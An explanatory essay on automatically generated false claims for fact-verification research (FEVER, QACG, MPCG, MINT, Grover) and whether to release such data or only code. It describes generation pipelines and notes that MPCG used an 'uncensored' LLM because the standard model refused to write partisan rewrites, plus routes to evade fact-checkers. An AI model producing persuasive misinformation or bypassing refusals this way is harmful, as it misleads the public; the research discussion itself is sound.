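# Automatically Generated False Claims: Misinformation Risk and the Decision to Release Them

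## How and why researchers generate false claims

Fact verification is the task of deciding by machine whether a piece of evidence supports a short factual statement, refutes it, or does neither. Researchers train fact-verification systems on labelled examples, many of which must be false. Fact-checking websites have collected thousands of false statements, but the evidence is in long articles that are hard for a machine to parse, so researchers create their own false statements. People first wrote these by hand. Software now does much of the writing, and a single project can produce several hundred thousand statements.

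People disagree about what should happen to those statements afterwards. Someone could spread them as disinformation, which is false information spread in order to deceive (misinformation is any false information). A web crawler could also collect them from a public page, and an AI system could then repeat them as fact without anyone intending it. Some research groups publish everything anyway, while others publish the code that generates the statements but withhold the statements themselves. There is a case for restricting the code as well. How much this matters depends on what the statements look like, and they vary more than a single name for them suggests.

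### The labels, and why refuted claims run short

A claim in automated fact-checking is one short factual statement that someone can check against evidence. A system is given a claim and either receives a passage of evidence with it or finds one in a source such as Wikipedia. The system then labels the claim "supported", "refuted", or "not enough information".

These labels describe how a claim relates to a particular body of evidence, not whether it is true or false. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false" in *FEVER*, the dataset behind much of the later work, because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. A refuted claim can be true if the passage is wrong or out of date, and a claim that the passage neither supports nor refutes can be a well-known fact. A project can therefore report a very large number of refuted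 claims without anybody knowing how many of them are false.

Verification models need refuted claims in their training data because a model that sees only supported claims can score perfectly by answering "supported" every time. Reference texts don't supply refuted claims, since a sentence copied from Wikipedia is one that Wikipedia supports. Researchers therefore have to make true sentences false, in enough different ways that the model learns to compare claims with evidence instead of learning to recognize altered sentences.

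Researchers who generate false claims usually say their purpose is to fight misinformation. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and found that 82 gave limiting misinformation as their aim, but 56 of the 100 were vague about how this would happen. Typically, the vague papers said a system would identify false claims but did not explain who would then do what. The introduction to FEVER is one of their examples. The best-supported benefit is therefore a better-trained model, and few of the papers have tested whether the public benefits as well.

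### FEVER, where people wrote the false claims

People wrote all 185,445 claims in FEVER. The 50 annotators worked in two stages. In the first, an annotator saw a sentence from one of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote simple claims from it. In the second, annotators altered the claims by rephrasing them, negating them, replacing something in them with a similar or a dissimilar thing, or making them more specific or more general. The guidelines used "Barack Obama toured the UK" as an example. Its negation was "Obama has never been to the UK before", and replacing the UK with a similar thing gave "Barack Obama visited France". The instructions used the word "misinformation" for the untrue versions and suggested spending about a minute on each.

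Altering a claim does not determine its label. In the Obama example, a president can tour the UK and also visit France. So in the second stage annotators looked for evidence and labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from. Thorne and colleagues advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on each. At that limit, labelling the whole dataset would take about 6,000 to 9,000 hours, work that later projects set out to avoid.

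The hours of work produced accurate labels. When the researchers rechecked 227 examples, they found 4 mislabeled. They had told annotators to err on the side of caution, which they illustrated with the claim "Shakira is Canadian" and a Wikipedia sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. The sentence does not refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships, so the right label is "not enough information".

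Thorne and colleagues published the dataset, including the false claims, along with the annotation interfaces and a simple baseline system. Most of the projects described here have trained or tested models on the dataset.

FEVER had two shortcomings as training data. Its training portion held 80,035 supported claims but only 29,775 refuted ones. Worse, the wording of the hand-written claims often gave away the label. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) trained a language model called RoBERTa on FEVER's claims without the evidence needed to check them. Guessing between "supported" and "refuted" would have been right about half the time, but the model was right 79% of the time, compared with 92% when the evidence was included. People who make up false claims apparently fall into habits of wording that a model can learn without checking the claims.

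*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test set, FEVER-Symmetric, to expose this. Each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so a model that looks only at the claim does no better than chance. Models trained on FEVER scored lower on this set than on the ordinary test. Researchers therefore wanted more refuted claims, produced at lower cost and without a recognisable style.

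### QACG, step by step

In *Zero-shot Fact Verification by Claim Generation*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to generate claims with software. Their generator, QACG (Question Answering for Claim Generation), produces a question from the evidence and then uses that question to produce a claim.

When a passage answers a question, combining the question with the correct answer produces a statement the passage supports, and combining it with a wrong answer produces a statement the passage refutes. If the passage does not answer the question, it does not contain enough information to judge the resulting statement. The way each claim is constructed therefore determines its label, so nobody has to read the claim to assign one.

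One of the paper's examples starts from a Wikipedia passage that lists Budapest's places in various rankings, including seventh on Forbes's list of Europe's most idyllic places to live.

1. It finds the named entities in the passage, that is, the names, places, numbers and similar items that could serve as answers. One of them is "7th".
2. It generates a question to which that entity is the answer, something like "Where does Budapest rank among idyllic places to live in Europe?" A neural network called BART does this. Pan and colleagues had trained it on SQuAD, a large collection of reading-comprehension questions.
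3. For a refuted claim, it swaps the correct answer for a similar wrong one. A tool called Sense2Vec, which measures how alike phrases are in use, supplies the five phrases closest to "7th", and the program picks among them at random. Some simple rules discard replacements that overlap too much with the original wording. In this case the replacement was "11th".
4. It turns the question and answer into a sentence. A second BART model does this, having learned from pairs of questions and answers that people had rewritten as statements.

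With the correct answer, the output was "Budapest ranks 7th in terms of idyllic places to live in Europe". With a different answer swapped in, it was "Budapest ranks in 11th in terms of idyllic places to live in Europe", which is wrong and slightly clumsy. Another swap changed the continent in a different claim, making Budapest the most liveable city in Asia.

Claims for the third label need a question whose answer is not in the passage. The program takes five other sentences at random from the same Wikipedia article, generates a question about something in them, and turns it into a correct statement. One result was "Budapest is the capital of Hungary", which is true, but the passage about rankings does not contain enough information to confirm it.

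Pan and colleagues ran QACG over the 18,541 Wikipedia articles in FEVER's training set. It produced 176,370 supported claims, 360,924 refuted claims and 258,452 claims labeled "not enough information". This was about five times as many claims as FEVER's annotators had provided for training, and twelve times as many refuted ones. Pan and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 claims of each type.

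### What the generated claims were good for

Pan and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how often the model is right when it gives a label with what share of the cases that deserve the label it finds. Random guessing scores 50 on FEVER-Symmetric. RoBERTa scored 77.1 after training on the generated claims, without any human-labelled ones. The researchers estimated that reaching that score with hand-made examples would have taken more than 2,000. The same model scored 85.5 when it trained on all of FEVER.

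The commonly quoted jump from 50 to 77 somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because 50 is what guessing would score. The best rival approach that also used no human-labelled claims relied on facts a language model had already absorbed, and it scored 67.8, about nine points lower. The method still depended on human labour. People had written the questions and statements used to train the two BART models, and FEVER's annotators had picked out the evidence passages.

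The better case for the work is that generated claims help when human-labelled ones are scarce. RoBERTa scored 52.9, barely above guessing, when trained only on 50 human-labelled claims of each type. It scored 78.6 when it was trained on generated claims first and then on the same 50 of each type. A group that wants to check claims in a new field, and can get a hundred labelled examples but not a hundred thousand, therefore gains a great deal from a generator. The generated claims also seem to have lacked the giveaway style of the hand-written ones. The RoBERTa trained on FEVER scored almost ten points lower on FEVER-Symmetric than on ordinary FEVER claims, while the one trained on QACG claims scored only one point lower.

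The claims QACG generated were shallow, though, because it mostly swaps one fact for another within a sentence. Pan and colleagues looked at samples of FEVER's human-written claims and found that 38% of the supported ones and 16% of the refuted ones took common sense or outside knowledge to verify, such as inferring that someone who has been to Chad has been to a country in Africa. They thought this difference between the generated and human-written claims was the main limit on the system's performance.

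### How many "refuted" claims are false?

Nobody checked all 360,924 refuted claims individually, and replacing the correct answer sometimes produces another true claim. For example, if the question is who produced the film *Avatar*, replacing James Cameron with Jon Landau gives a true sentence, because Landau also produced it. Pan and colleagues found 2 such claims in a random sample of 100 and left these cases in as noise.

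If the 2% error rate in the sample of 100 held across all 360,924 claims that QACG labelled "refuted", about 7,200 of them were true. But the sample is too small to give a precise rate. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 0.24% to 7%, which corresponds to roughly 900 to 25,000 mislabelled claims. These estimates assume that the 100 were a fair sample of the refuted claims.

It also covers only one kind of error. Another is that the generated question may not fit the passage. Two raters examined 100 generated questions with their answers and judged that the passage properly answered 89.5% of them. Supported claims are affected too, and if the same error rate held across all 176,370 of them, about 18,500 would rest on a faulty question. Some of those will be garbled and harmless. Others may be false statements labeled "supported", which is arguably worse than the reverse, since anyone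 who filtered the file by label would keep them. Question quality also affects the trained model. When Pan and colleagues substituted an older question generator, whose questions the passage answered only 63% of the time, F1 on FEVER-Symmetric fell from 76 to 62.

A swapped answer can differ from the original without contradicting it. Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) tested this in biomedicine in *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*. They took 100 claims, replaced one entity in each with a random entity of the same type, and asked annotators whether the new claim was definitely false given the original. The annotators judged that 1 claim was definitely false, 81 might be true, and 1 was definitely true. The rest were too garbled to judge.

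That figure does not transfer directly to QACG. Random replacement is cruder than picking a close neighbour, and swaps are less likely to produce false claims in biomedicine, because one gene's part in a process seldom rules out another's, whereas a city has only one place in a given ranking. Still, the two tests together suggest that 2 in 100 is closer to a lower limit than to the full error rate. A file of "refuted" claims made by swapping will contain plain falsehoods, some accidental truths, and a possibly large number of sentences whose truth nobody has established.

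### Better swaps, then whole paragraphs

Wright and colleagues wanted alterations that contradict the original more reliably. Their method, KBIN (Knowledge Base Informed Negations), uses UMLS, a resource that merges hundreds of biomedical vocabularies into one hierarchy of concepts. The program looks up a term from the claim and finds its siblings in the hierarchy, keeping only those of the same type, so that it replaces a drug with another drug. It then selects the 20 siblings closest in meaning and substitutes each into the sentence. A language model filters the results for fluent wording, and another model picks the version that most strongly contradicts the original. Since UMLS also covers some verbs, the swap can reverse a finding. For example, a signal that "prevents" some stimulation becomes one that "accelerates" it.

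KBIN did better than random replacement on the same strict test, with 15 claims in 100 definitely false, though another 75 might have been true. A model trained on generated claims still scored an F1 of 71 on a set of expert-written scientific claims, about nine-tenths of the 77.7 achieved with human-written training claims. Apparently a verifier can learn a lot from approximate contradictions, which makes it harder to judge from a good training result how false the training text was.

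Researchers have since switched to large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text and write text in reply to an instruction. An LLM can rewrite a whole sentence around an error instead of just swapping one word for another. *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025) used an LLM to produce contradictory claims by negation, by changing an entity, or by reversing the direction of an argument, as well as claims that added plausible details found nowhere in the source. Three annotators checked 180 of the contradictory claims and agreed with the label for 99.16% of them. Training a verifier on a mix of contradictions and unsupported additions worked better than training it on the additions alone, although the gains in accuracy were modest.

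Zhao and Flanigan (2025), in *SYNTHVERIFY*, dropped the source document. Their LLM generates a topic, writes a passage of evidence about it, and then writes claims that the passage supports, refutes or leaves open. One passage describes an invented, unnamed politician who announced a 12% rise in infrastructure spending when audits had found 8%. A claim that contradicts this passage is labeled refuted, but it isn't false about any real person or event. The labels were also less reliable, matching the majority view of three human judges 79.6% of the time in a sample of 50. Even so, training on the invented material raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter LLM across eight test sets from 39.8% to 59.9%, while training on QACG's claims raised it only to 42.7%.

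In *Med-V1*, the largest recent effort, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the US National Library of Medicine, wanted an inexpensive way to check what LLMs write about medicine, rather than a way to fight online rumours. They had reason for concern, because when they asked GPT-5 for referenced answers to medical questions in the usual citation styles, roughly half of the citations that led to a real article did not support the statement attached to them.

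To train a small checking model, researchers sampled a million articles from PubMed, the index of biomedical research, and had an LLM write two claims for each, one that the article should support and one that it should refute. They then paired each claim with related articles from a search, and a panel of three LLMs voted on the final label for every pair. The dataset has 1.5 million pairs, of which 25.3%, or about 380,000, are contradictions. In a sample of 100 pairs, with support, neutral and contradiction as the only options, the panel's labels matched the consensus of human annotators 87 times, while individual annotators matched it between 73 and 78 times.

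A claim labeled "refuted" is not necessarily false. In one pair, the LLM had written, based on one article, that the drug aprotinin reduces blood loss in liver transplants better than a named alternative. A second article reported the opposite, so the pair was included in the set as a strong contradiction, but that label does not establish which drug is better. Jin and colleagues have made the training data, models and code public.

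### Text written to persuade

The claims described so far are dull sentences about rankings, films, genes and blood loss, and their errors advance no one's agenda. Even FEVER's human writers kept to uncontroversial topics. Expanded guidelines required annotators to flag anything related to death, recent large-scale disasters, or controversial religious and social statements.

*MPCG* (Chong, Tang and Tung, 2025) describes a generator built to imitate how a political rumour changes as it passes between people of different convictions. The generator starts with a claim that the fact-checking website PolitiFact has already assessed, along with the background to it. An LLM then restates the claim as a Democrat, a Republican or a Moderate might put it. It does this for three rounds, and the later rounds build on the earlier versions. The researchers used an "uncensored" LLM because the standard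 version of the same model often refused. They generated 10,170 new claims from 678 starting claims, and generating and labelling them took about two days.

Unlike QACG's claims, these are shaped for an audience. About 41% of the original PolitiFact claims were negative in tone. In the first round, the share rose to 54% for the Democratic persona and 47% for the Republican one, and fell to 22% for the Moderate. In scores from software that measures moral language, the Democratic versions leaned most on fairness and care and the Republican versions most on authority.

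Chong and colleagues had 30 graduates judge the generated claims for fluency, factuality and faithfulness to the persona, but did not measure whether the claims changed anyone's mind, so the study does not show whether the intended audience would believe them. The rewritten claims required about 14 or 15 years of schooling to read, compared with 9 for PolitiFact's originals. The best detector's F1 score fell from 71.7 on the original claims to 36.1 on the first round of rewrites, though part of that drop may be due to errors in the reference labels, which an LLM assigned.

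Not all of this material is false. PolitiFact had rated a third of the starting claims true and another third half true, and the personas were free to say accurate things. Chong and colleagues add that some of the output reads as opinion that nobody could check.

The phrase "generated false claims" covers both a wrong rank for Budapest and a partisan rewrite of a live political dispute. A sensible release policy might well treat the two differently, since the first would be of little use to a propagandist. The biomedical claims are a third case. They are as flat in style as QACG's, but a reader who believed a false one about a drug could come to harm.

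### The parts a project can release

A group that has run a claim generator ends up with several products, and it can publish or withhold each of them separately.

- The claims are the generated sentences, with or without the evidence passages that go with them.
- The labels record which claims the evidence supports, refutes or leaves open. Without them a reader cannot tell the deliberate errors from the accurate statements.
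- The code carries out the steps. Anyone who runs QACG's code gets claims of the same kind, though not the same sentences, because the swaps are random.
- The prompts are the written instructions to an LLM. For a generator such as MPCG they carry much of the method, whereas QACG has none.
- The weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. They may belong to the models that write the claims or to the verifier that trained on them.
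- The results are the scores, error counts and sample outputs in the paper. They normally include a few of the false claims, as with Budapest.

QACG's code repository, teacherpeterpan's *Zero-shot-Fact-Verification-by-Claim-Generation*, shows that code, data, model weights and generated claims can be kept in separate places. The repository contains the code, and its instructions link elsewhere for the processed FEVER data, the weights of the model that turns answers into sentences, and a folder with the full set of generated claims. The paper had said that its authors would release the code but not the output.

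## The case for releasing the code and withholding the claims

The QACG paper ends with a one-paragraph ethics statement that includes a promise to publish the code but not the output. The statement covers two dangers, and this remedy affects them very differently.

### The argument in the 2021 ethics statement

Pan and colleagues first address the worry that claims can be harmful or biased. They answer that QACG generates only plain factual claims and that they use Wikipedia as their source of objective fact. Anyone who uses the method on other texts needs an equally trustworthy source, because QACG run on a propaganda site would label the site's statements "supported".

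The rest of the paragraph is about release. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Someone could generate refuted claims and spread them as misinformation.
2. If the claims are on a public website, a crawler (a program that collects web pages in bulk) may copy them, and other systems may then use them for "inference".
3. Pan and colleagues need the claims only to train a fact-verification model.
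4. Other researchers can repeat the experiments by running the code themselves.
5. Pan and colleagues will therefore release the code "but not the output", and they advise others against putting generated claims on public websites.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If other researchers can get what they need by rerunning the code, withholding the claims does almost no harm to science, and even a small risk justifies it. Pan and colleagues did not estimate how likely either harm was, and by their own reasoning they hardly needed to.

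Released false claims could mislead a model during training or during inference, which in machine learning usually means running a finished model. In 2021, the obvious case at inference was a fact-checking system that searches the web for evidence about Budapest, finds the sentence that ranks it 11th, and counts that sentence as evidence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training on documents changed a model's beliefs even when the documents were clearly synthetic and false, so a "refuted" label in the file might not be much protection.

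### How the policy does against each danger

Withholding the generated claims works well against unintended uptake by crawlers, which copy published text but don't install software and run it. The code contains none of the claims it produces, so the only false claims made public are the few examples in the paper, which appear next to their labels. However, anyone can undo the policy by rerunning the code and posting the results, which Pan and colleagues could only advise against.

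The policy is much weaker against deliberate misuse. The ethics statement describes a misuser who generates refuted claims and then spreads them. That person needs the generator, which Pan and colleagues said they would publish. Withholding the claims already generated stops only people who would spread ready-made false claims but wouldn't go to the trouble of generating their own.

Generating false claims with the released code takes modest effort. Pan and colleagues give a command for each stage in the repository's instructions, and the last command has a setting that lets a user request only refuted claims. The main nuisance is that the instructions call for Python 3.7.3 and similarly old versions of several libraries. The repository also writes questions with a model called T5 instead of the BART model described in the paper. A propagandist wouldn't mind this difference, though it might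 bother a scientist who wants to repeat the experiment exactly.

### What friction is worth

A defender of the policy can accept these objections and still argue that a safeguard is worth having even if it doesn't stop determined people. Many people who spread falsehoods use whatever is at hand. Some would copy a false claim about Budapest's rank from a spreadsheet, but very few would set up a neural network to generate one.

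A released file of claims can also lose its labels as it spreads. Someone downloads it, drops the label column, and reposts it under another name, and after a few such steps nobody who sees the claims knows that a program wrote them to be wrong. If only the code is released, someone has to run it and choose the setting for refuted claims to produce a new batch. That person may be malicious, but they can't produce the false claims by accident. Withholding the claims also keeps the choice open, because a research group can publish them later if the fears prove unfounded but can't recall a file that strangers have copied.

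This is a good defence, but it protects more in some cases than in others. A propagandist needs only a few dozen claims on a chosen subject, and QACG's file of 360,924 claims, full of wrong rankings and misattributed film awards, is a poor place to look for them. Withholding that file therefore probably prevents very little misuse. Withholding would matter more if the claims could do damage as they stand, because they were persuasive or about medicine.

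### MPCG, the same policy for political claims

MPCG rewrites fact-checked political claims for Democrats, Republicans and Moderates. Chong and colleagues said in 2025 that they would not release any of the generated claims because such content could be misused. They published the code and configuration so that researchers could replicate the method "under controlled settings".

Anyone can get the settings used to generate the claims. Chong and colleagues link to the code in their abstract and include the prompts in an appendix. The "uncensored" LLM that generates the claims is on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and data.

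Chong and colleagues took two days to produce their 10,170 claims, or about 210 an hour, using GPT-4o-mini and one A100 (a powerful data-centre GPU) on Google's Colab service. A misuser with the same hardware and a working copy of the code would need at most about two days to produce as many, because they wouldn't need the truth labels and could skip the steps in which the LLM states its intent and explains its claim. At 210 claims an hour, fifty would take around a quarter of an hour.

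Setup takes extra time, but perhaps not much. Chong and colleagues scraped 22,408 PolitiFact articles and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the background to each claim, but someone with a particular rumour in mind could type it in and leave the background out. When Chong and colleagues omitted it, the average relevance score that GPT-4o-mini gave the output fell only from 3.54 to 3.40 on a five-point scale.

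A further problem with withholding the claims but publishing the generator is that a propagandist would prefer the generator. The withheld claims are variations on statements that PolitiFact had checked by March 2025, and political claims become dated, while the generator can be used to produce claims about this week's news.

The policy works better against accidents. QACG's sentences are often noticeably clumsy, but MPCG's read like ordinary partisan talk, and a crawler that collected ten thousand of them would pick up little to mark them as synthetic. Chong and colleagues note that people could mistake the generated claims for real texts. Keeping the file off the web removes most of that risk. The two-day limit doesn't affect it, because running MPCG is a deliberate act.

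### What happened to the original policy

QACG's repository no longer matches the ethics statement. In the README, the repository's instruction page, Pan and colleagues link to the full set of generated claims in the project's Google Cloud storage. The link appears in copies of the README from September 2025 and 19 April 2026. Under the instructions for training the verifier, the user puts the file of generated claims in the data folder, and the training command reads it from there.

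The README has no warning about the claims, no date for when the link was added, and no explanation of why the repository departs from the paper. There is no good basis for guessing the date or the reason. The two copies show that the link was there on those dates, but not that the folder still held the file or was open to everyone, although the README does describe the processed FEVER data in the same Google Cloud storage as publicly available.

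At the least, QACG can't serve as an example of a project that withheld its claims and came to no harm, since it apparently offered them for some of the time. The episode also shows that code-only release is hard to sustain, because maintainers have to keep to the decision every time they update the repository, possibly for years. A single link to the claims is enough to end the policy, and deleting it later doesn't remove copies people have already made.

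### Is a file in cloud storage as exposed as a web page?

The ethics statement warned especially about public websites, and a folder in cloud storage is not quite a public website. Crawlers mostly find pages by following links, so to pick up the claims, a crawler would need a link that works without signing in. Whoever used the crawl would then have to keep the data file's contents as text.

The first condition may well fail. A file in Google's storage has more than one address. The README's address for the processed FEVER data is of a kind that always requires visitors to sign in, even when the owner has made the file public, according to Google Cloud's *Request endpoints*. If the link to the claims is of the same kind, a crawler that followed it would get no further than a sign-in page.

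However, a public file also has an open address. Google Cloud's *Access public data* shows how to form it from the name of the file and the name of the "bucket", or storage area, that holds it. The README contains the names of the bucket and folder and what is probably the file's name, so a person could work out the open address in a minute. An ordinary crawler would find the file that way only if somebody posted the open address on a page it visits.

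File type is the other obstacle. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of the web is a standard source of training text for LLMs, publishes both the raw material it collects and a plain-text version extracted from HTML, the format of web pages. QACG's claims are in JSON, a format for structured data, so even if the crawler fetched the file, the claims would be in the raw archive but ordinarily not in the plain-text version. According to a profile on Hugging Face, HTML made up about 90% of the April 2026 crawl, and the rest included tens of millions of PDFs and smaller numbers of many other file types, including plain text. A company that processes the raw archive or runs its own crawler can keep any file types it chooses.

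The claims are less exposed in a cloud folder than on a web page, perhaps much less. Searching the large crawls for QACG's odder sentences would show whether they include this particular dataset. But the protection lasts only until one user copies the file to a site that displays data as ordinary web pages.

If the folder is open, it hardly hinders a person, since anyone with a Google account can download all the claims at once, with the refuted ones already marked. Compared with a code-only release, it keeps some of the protection against crawlers but removes the friction that was supposed to discourage casual misuse.

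### Other projects that hold text back

Several projects since 2024 have published their methods but withheld some of the text. Unlike MPCG, most of them offer the withheld text to researchers who ask for it. The projects have different reasons for these similar policies.

*Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how LLMs respond to misinformation, and in particular the gap between how credible they say it is and how they then act, cites fear of misuse as the reason for restricting access to some of its material. The researchers said they would release the test protocol, scoring rubric and analysis code, but share the false material designed to prompt an action only on request. That material uses fictional scenarios, placeholder names and links that don't work, so it would be of limited use to a deceiver even if it leaked. This policy is the closest match to the first half of the 2021 argument,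 and it has an advantage over QACG's version because running the protocol and rubric doesn't generate false claims.

*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checked 366 diary-like entries against the record of a real private individual's life. An LLM had written the entries, one for each day of a year, as that person's autobiography. Only 12 passed. Another 227 had weak support, the audit found no support for 108, and the record contradicted 19. The author kept the entries private because publishing them would attach those claims to a named person "in perpetuity". The code is public, as are the date and verdict for every entry, so anyone can recompute the main results.

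The possible harm to private people is a stronger reason for withholding than QACG had, because a false statement about a private person can hurt them as soon as an acquaintance reads it, even if no propagandist or crawler ever finds it. The public code analyses the verdicts, so running it doesn't recreate the entries. The policy therefore avoids the main objection to QACG's and MPCG's, but outsiders have to trust the individual verdicts unless they ask for the text.

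Some researchers also worry, for reasons unrelated to deception, that crawlers will add released test material to the training data of future LLMs. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) describes a plan to keep a labelled set of machine-written news on a private server, partly to prevent this. A model that has seen the test material can score well without being better at the task, and results from different years stop being comparable. *EA-Graph* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write software, makes the same argument about test material that isn't misinformation. Its design is public, but the generated test environments and their answers are available only on justified request, because crawlers "would ingest it within weeks of posting".

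That estimate of a few weeks is asserted rather than measured. Still, protecting a test is a solid reason to withhold data, even if every sentence in the data is true. That reason applies less easily to QACG, because its generated claims were for training and its test claims came from FEVER, which was already public.

*Lost in Speech* (2026) is a dataset for detecting false content in speech and transcripts, built from Kazakhstani news. For real-world fake stories, it links to the published fact-checks and omits the fake text to avoid circulating new misinformation. But it includes false rewrites of news articles that an LLM produced for the project, under a research-only licence. This seems backwards, because fact-checkers had already debunked all of the real-world fakes, while the rewrites were new falsehoods that none had addressed. The dataset labels the rewrites by type and severity,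 which helps as long as the labels stay attached.

*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) did the opposite of the 2021 policy, publishing the disinformation that the LLMs had written and withholding the prompts. It described this as a compromise between preventing misuse and letting others replicate the work. It also reserved the right to limit the texts to non-commercial research and forbid resharing. This approach is better suited than MPCG's to preventing deliberate misuse, because a working prompt can produce new text on any subject, while a finished text covers only one. It offers less protection against crawlers, which can use the false text.

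Releasing the claims could also help people generate new ones. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research and Development* (2024) notes that people could use a synthetic dataset of harmful content to train a new generator, and therefore treats both the datasets and the models that produce them as needing control.

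## The case for publishing the generated claims

Several research groups publish the false text they generate, and the most explicit recent defence of this practice comes from Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, examines what happens when several LLMs debate a question and some of them have read something untrue. For the study, they built MINT, a set of 10,278 false passages about 1,142 questions, meant to mislead AI systems.

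MINT's questions come from three public benchmarks that test common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge. For each question, the LLM Llama-3.3-70B wrote a plain false statement pointing to a wrong answer. It then rewrote the statement eight times, once with no set style and once each as clickbait, hoax, rumour, satire, propaganda, slanted framing and conspiracy theory. Anyone can download the passages from Hugging Face, the code is public, and the prompts are in the paper's appendix. MINT therefore releases every kind of material that the QACG or MPCG teams promised to withhold.

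### Why the MINT team thought release was safe

Becker and colleagues "believe the benefit outweighs the risk". The benefit they have in mind is that other researchers can run controlled studies of how AI agents cope with misinformation. They give three main reasons for thinking the risk is small:

- The passages are about common sense, benchmark ethics questions and trivia, and avoid health and elections.
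- Each passage belongs to a particular benchmark question, so it makes little sense as propaganda.
- The passages offer little that a general-purpose LLM wouldn't write on request.

They add that the release contains no personal data and no misinformation written by people.

The point about topics holds up well. Only the 3,429 passages on factual questions, a third of the set, are likely to contain false statements about the real world. The common-sense questions concern made-up scenarios, and the passages on ethics argue for the opposite of the benchmark's moral verdict. The third reason is close to true by construction, since a general-purpose LLM wrote the passages. That is not the case for MPCG's political claims, which a standard LLM often refused to write.

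MINT does include something that an LLM doesn't supply on request: two other LLMs' verdicts on whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. Depending on the benchmark, only 19% to 37% of passages passed both judges on both criteria. On the common-sense and ethics questions, the passages that passed the team's check misled a single LLM three to seven times as much as the others. Someone misusing the file could therefore tell which passages work best, although it is hard to see what they would gain by deceiving people about these questions.

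### Two releases that include health claims

Yang, Liu and colleagues could not have relied on harmless topics in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026). Their dataset, ContextConflict, contains 5,781 cases in which pieces of evidence disagree, and 1,004 of them involve misinformation. Some of the misinformation cases start from SciFact, a collection of biomedical claims paired with sentences from research abstracts. GPT-5 wrote contrary evidence in the same style, including citations like those that accompany experimental results. A false medical finding that reads like a research abstract could do more harm than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

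Yang and colleagues defend the release by describing how people should use the data. They mark every piece of evidence as factually correct or incorrect, promise usage guidelines, and say nobody should use the false samples to train models that generate misleading content. Unlike the MINT team, they don't argue that the text would be harmless if someone misused it. Their case depends on users keeping the labels and following the guidelines.

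Publishing datasets also lets other researchers reuse them, as Yang and colleagues did for ContextConflict. They drew on ten datasets in all, and about 70% of their cases came from earlier public datasets with the content preserved. Yang and colleagues sorted these cases by type of conflict. If the creators of those datasets had released only code, Yang and colleagues would have had to rebuild each dataset before they could start, and code can't reproduce the work of human annotators.

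*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) worked with claims that were already circulating. Fact-checkers use software to find out whether someone has already checked a claim, but the software can miss a match when people reword the claim as they share it. To test this, the paper used GPT-4o to edit these claims by adding typos and slang, negating them, replacing names, or rewriting them in dialects such as Nigerian Pidgin. One of the paper's examples is the claim that Covid-19 is only as deadly as seasonal flu.

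The researchers released the code and datasets for research and published the prompts so that others could reproduce the work. They acknowledged that people could use the prompts to generate misinformation, or to reword a false claim so that fact-checkers' software misses it. They also warned that the edited claims may be inaccurate and "should not be used to train models that learn facts from data". No other release described here comes closer to addressing unintended uptake. But the warning only works on people who read it, and a crawler would copy the claims anyway.

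Their results suggest that generated examples help defenders a lot with the kinds of rewording they imitate and much less with unfamiliar claims. Matching models are scored from 0 to 1 on how high they rank the right fact-check. Training a small model on pairs of original and edited claims raised its score on Pidgin claims from 0.65 to 0.80, but only from 0.525 to 0.539 on a separate set of new claims from fact-checking organisations. The best version of the small model on that set scored 0.621 without using the generated pairs.

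### MultiVerS and Grover

Researchers weighed benefits against risks similarly before LLMs became widely available. In *MULTIVERS*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2021) described a system that checks scientific claims against research abstracts. They recognised that bad actors could use the work to train disinformation generators that fool automated fact-checkers, for example by having the checker score each false claim and keeping those it accepts. They couldn't rule this out, but judged that the benefits of publishing the work and the models outweighed the risk. Their judgement is a weak precedent for releasing new false claims because they were defending the release of a fact-checker. They also did not estimate the size of the benefits or the risk.

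Two years earlier, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had argued more boldly, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, that publishing a generator is itself a defence. Their model, Grover, could write a whole news article from a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism". They then adapted Grover to tell its own articles from human ones, training it with 5,000 generated articles. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best other detector and 50% for guessing. They concluded that if generators stayed private, people would have little defence against them.

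The gap between 92% and 73% overstates how well the generator suited the task. The Grover that scored 92% had 1.5 billion weights, while none of its rivals had more than 355 million. A Grover with 355 million weights scored 79.5% on the same articles, against 70.1% for GPT-2, OpenAI's model of the same size. About half of the advantage therefore came from size. Accuracy also fell below 81% whenever the generator was larger than the detector, so an opponent with more money could train a bigger model and keep it private.

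Later that year, Zellers used that possibility as an argument for openness in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in The Gradient. The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, so Zellers argued that a serious adversary would probably build a larger model instead of using the published weights. Zellers also argued that current generators were too low in quality and too hard to control to do much damage, and that researchers needed access to the models to study defences.

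The release was more restricted than the argument for it would suggest. The team published the code and the weights of the smaller models, but gave the largest model only to research teams that applied, more than 30 of them. Zellers found this vetting slow and was uncomfortable that the team had made up the rules on its own.

### What became of the claim about detection

Later work did not support the idea that a generator is generally the best detector of its own text. RoBERTa, which researchers later trained on QACG's claims, was better at recognising GPT-2's text than GPT-2 itself, according to *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021). The survey *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) cites a study in which the Grover detector did poorly on text from other generators, although Zellers and colleagues had reported that it could also detect GPT-2's articles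 with 96% accuracy.

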